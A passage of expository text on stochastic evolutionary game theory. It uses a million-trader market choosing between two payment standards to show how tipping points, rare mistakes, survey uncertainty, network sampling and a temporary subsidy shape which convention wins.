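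This forecast depends on the teams. If everyone's ten contacts were scattered at random across the population, a person would rarely have four who used A by mistake. An approximation that treats the contacts as independent gives a share of about 5 percent using A and a tipping point of about 25 percent, so a population of 1,000 would be stuck. A survey of how many contacts people have could not distinguish the two cases. If the full network is known, theory is hardly needed, because simulating ten years takes only about half a million revisions.

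### A large market with rare mistakes

The final example is a market of one million traders who choose between two payment standards. Any trader may deal with any other, the payoffs are again those of the A/B game, and 20 percent of traders currently use A. Each trader reconsiders about once a month, knows what share of traders uses each standard, and makes a mistake one time in a thousand.

The mean dynamic leads to B, and after five months only about 0.2 percent of traders will still use A. The average time to escape from B, in months, is a number with more than 700,000 digits. The stationary distribution puts nearly all its weight on A, but it does not describe this market over any realistic horizon.

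The starting share matters much more. The tipping point is one third, and chance fluctuations in a population this large are only about 0.05 percentage points. But a survey of 1,000 traders has a standard error of about 1.5 points near the tipping point. If the survey found 32 percent at A, the forecaster could not be confident about the outcome, and surveying more traders would help far more than running more simulations.

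The forecast of B also depends on how many other traders each trader observes. If each looked at only two, A would spread from nothing to a majority by the tenth round of revisions, even with so few mistakes.

A change in payoffs could also move the market. If a subsidy raised the payoff from 2 to 5 when two traders both use A, the tipping point would fall to one sixth, below the current 20 percent. Nearly everyone who reconsidered would then choose A, and its share would pass one third in less than a week. The subsidy could then end, because A would be the better choice without it.
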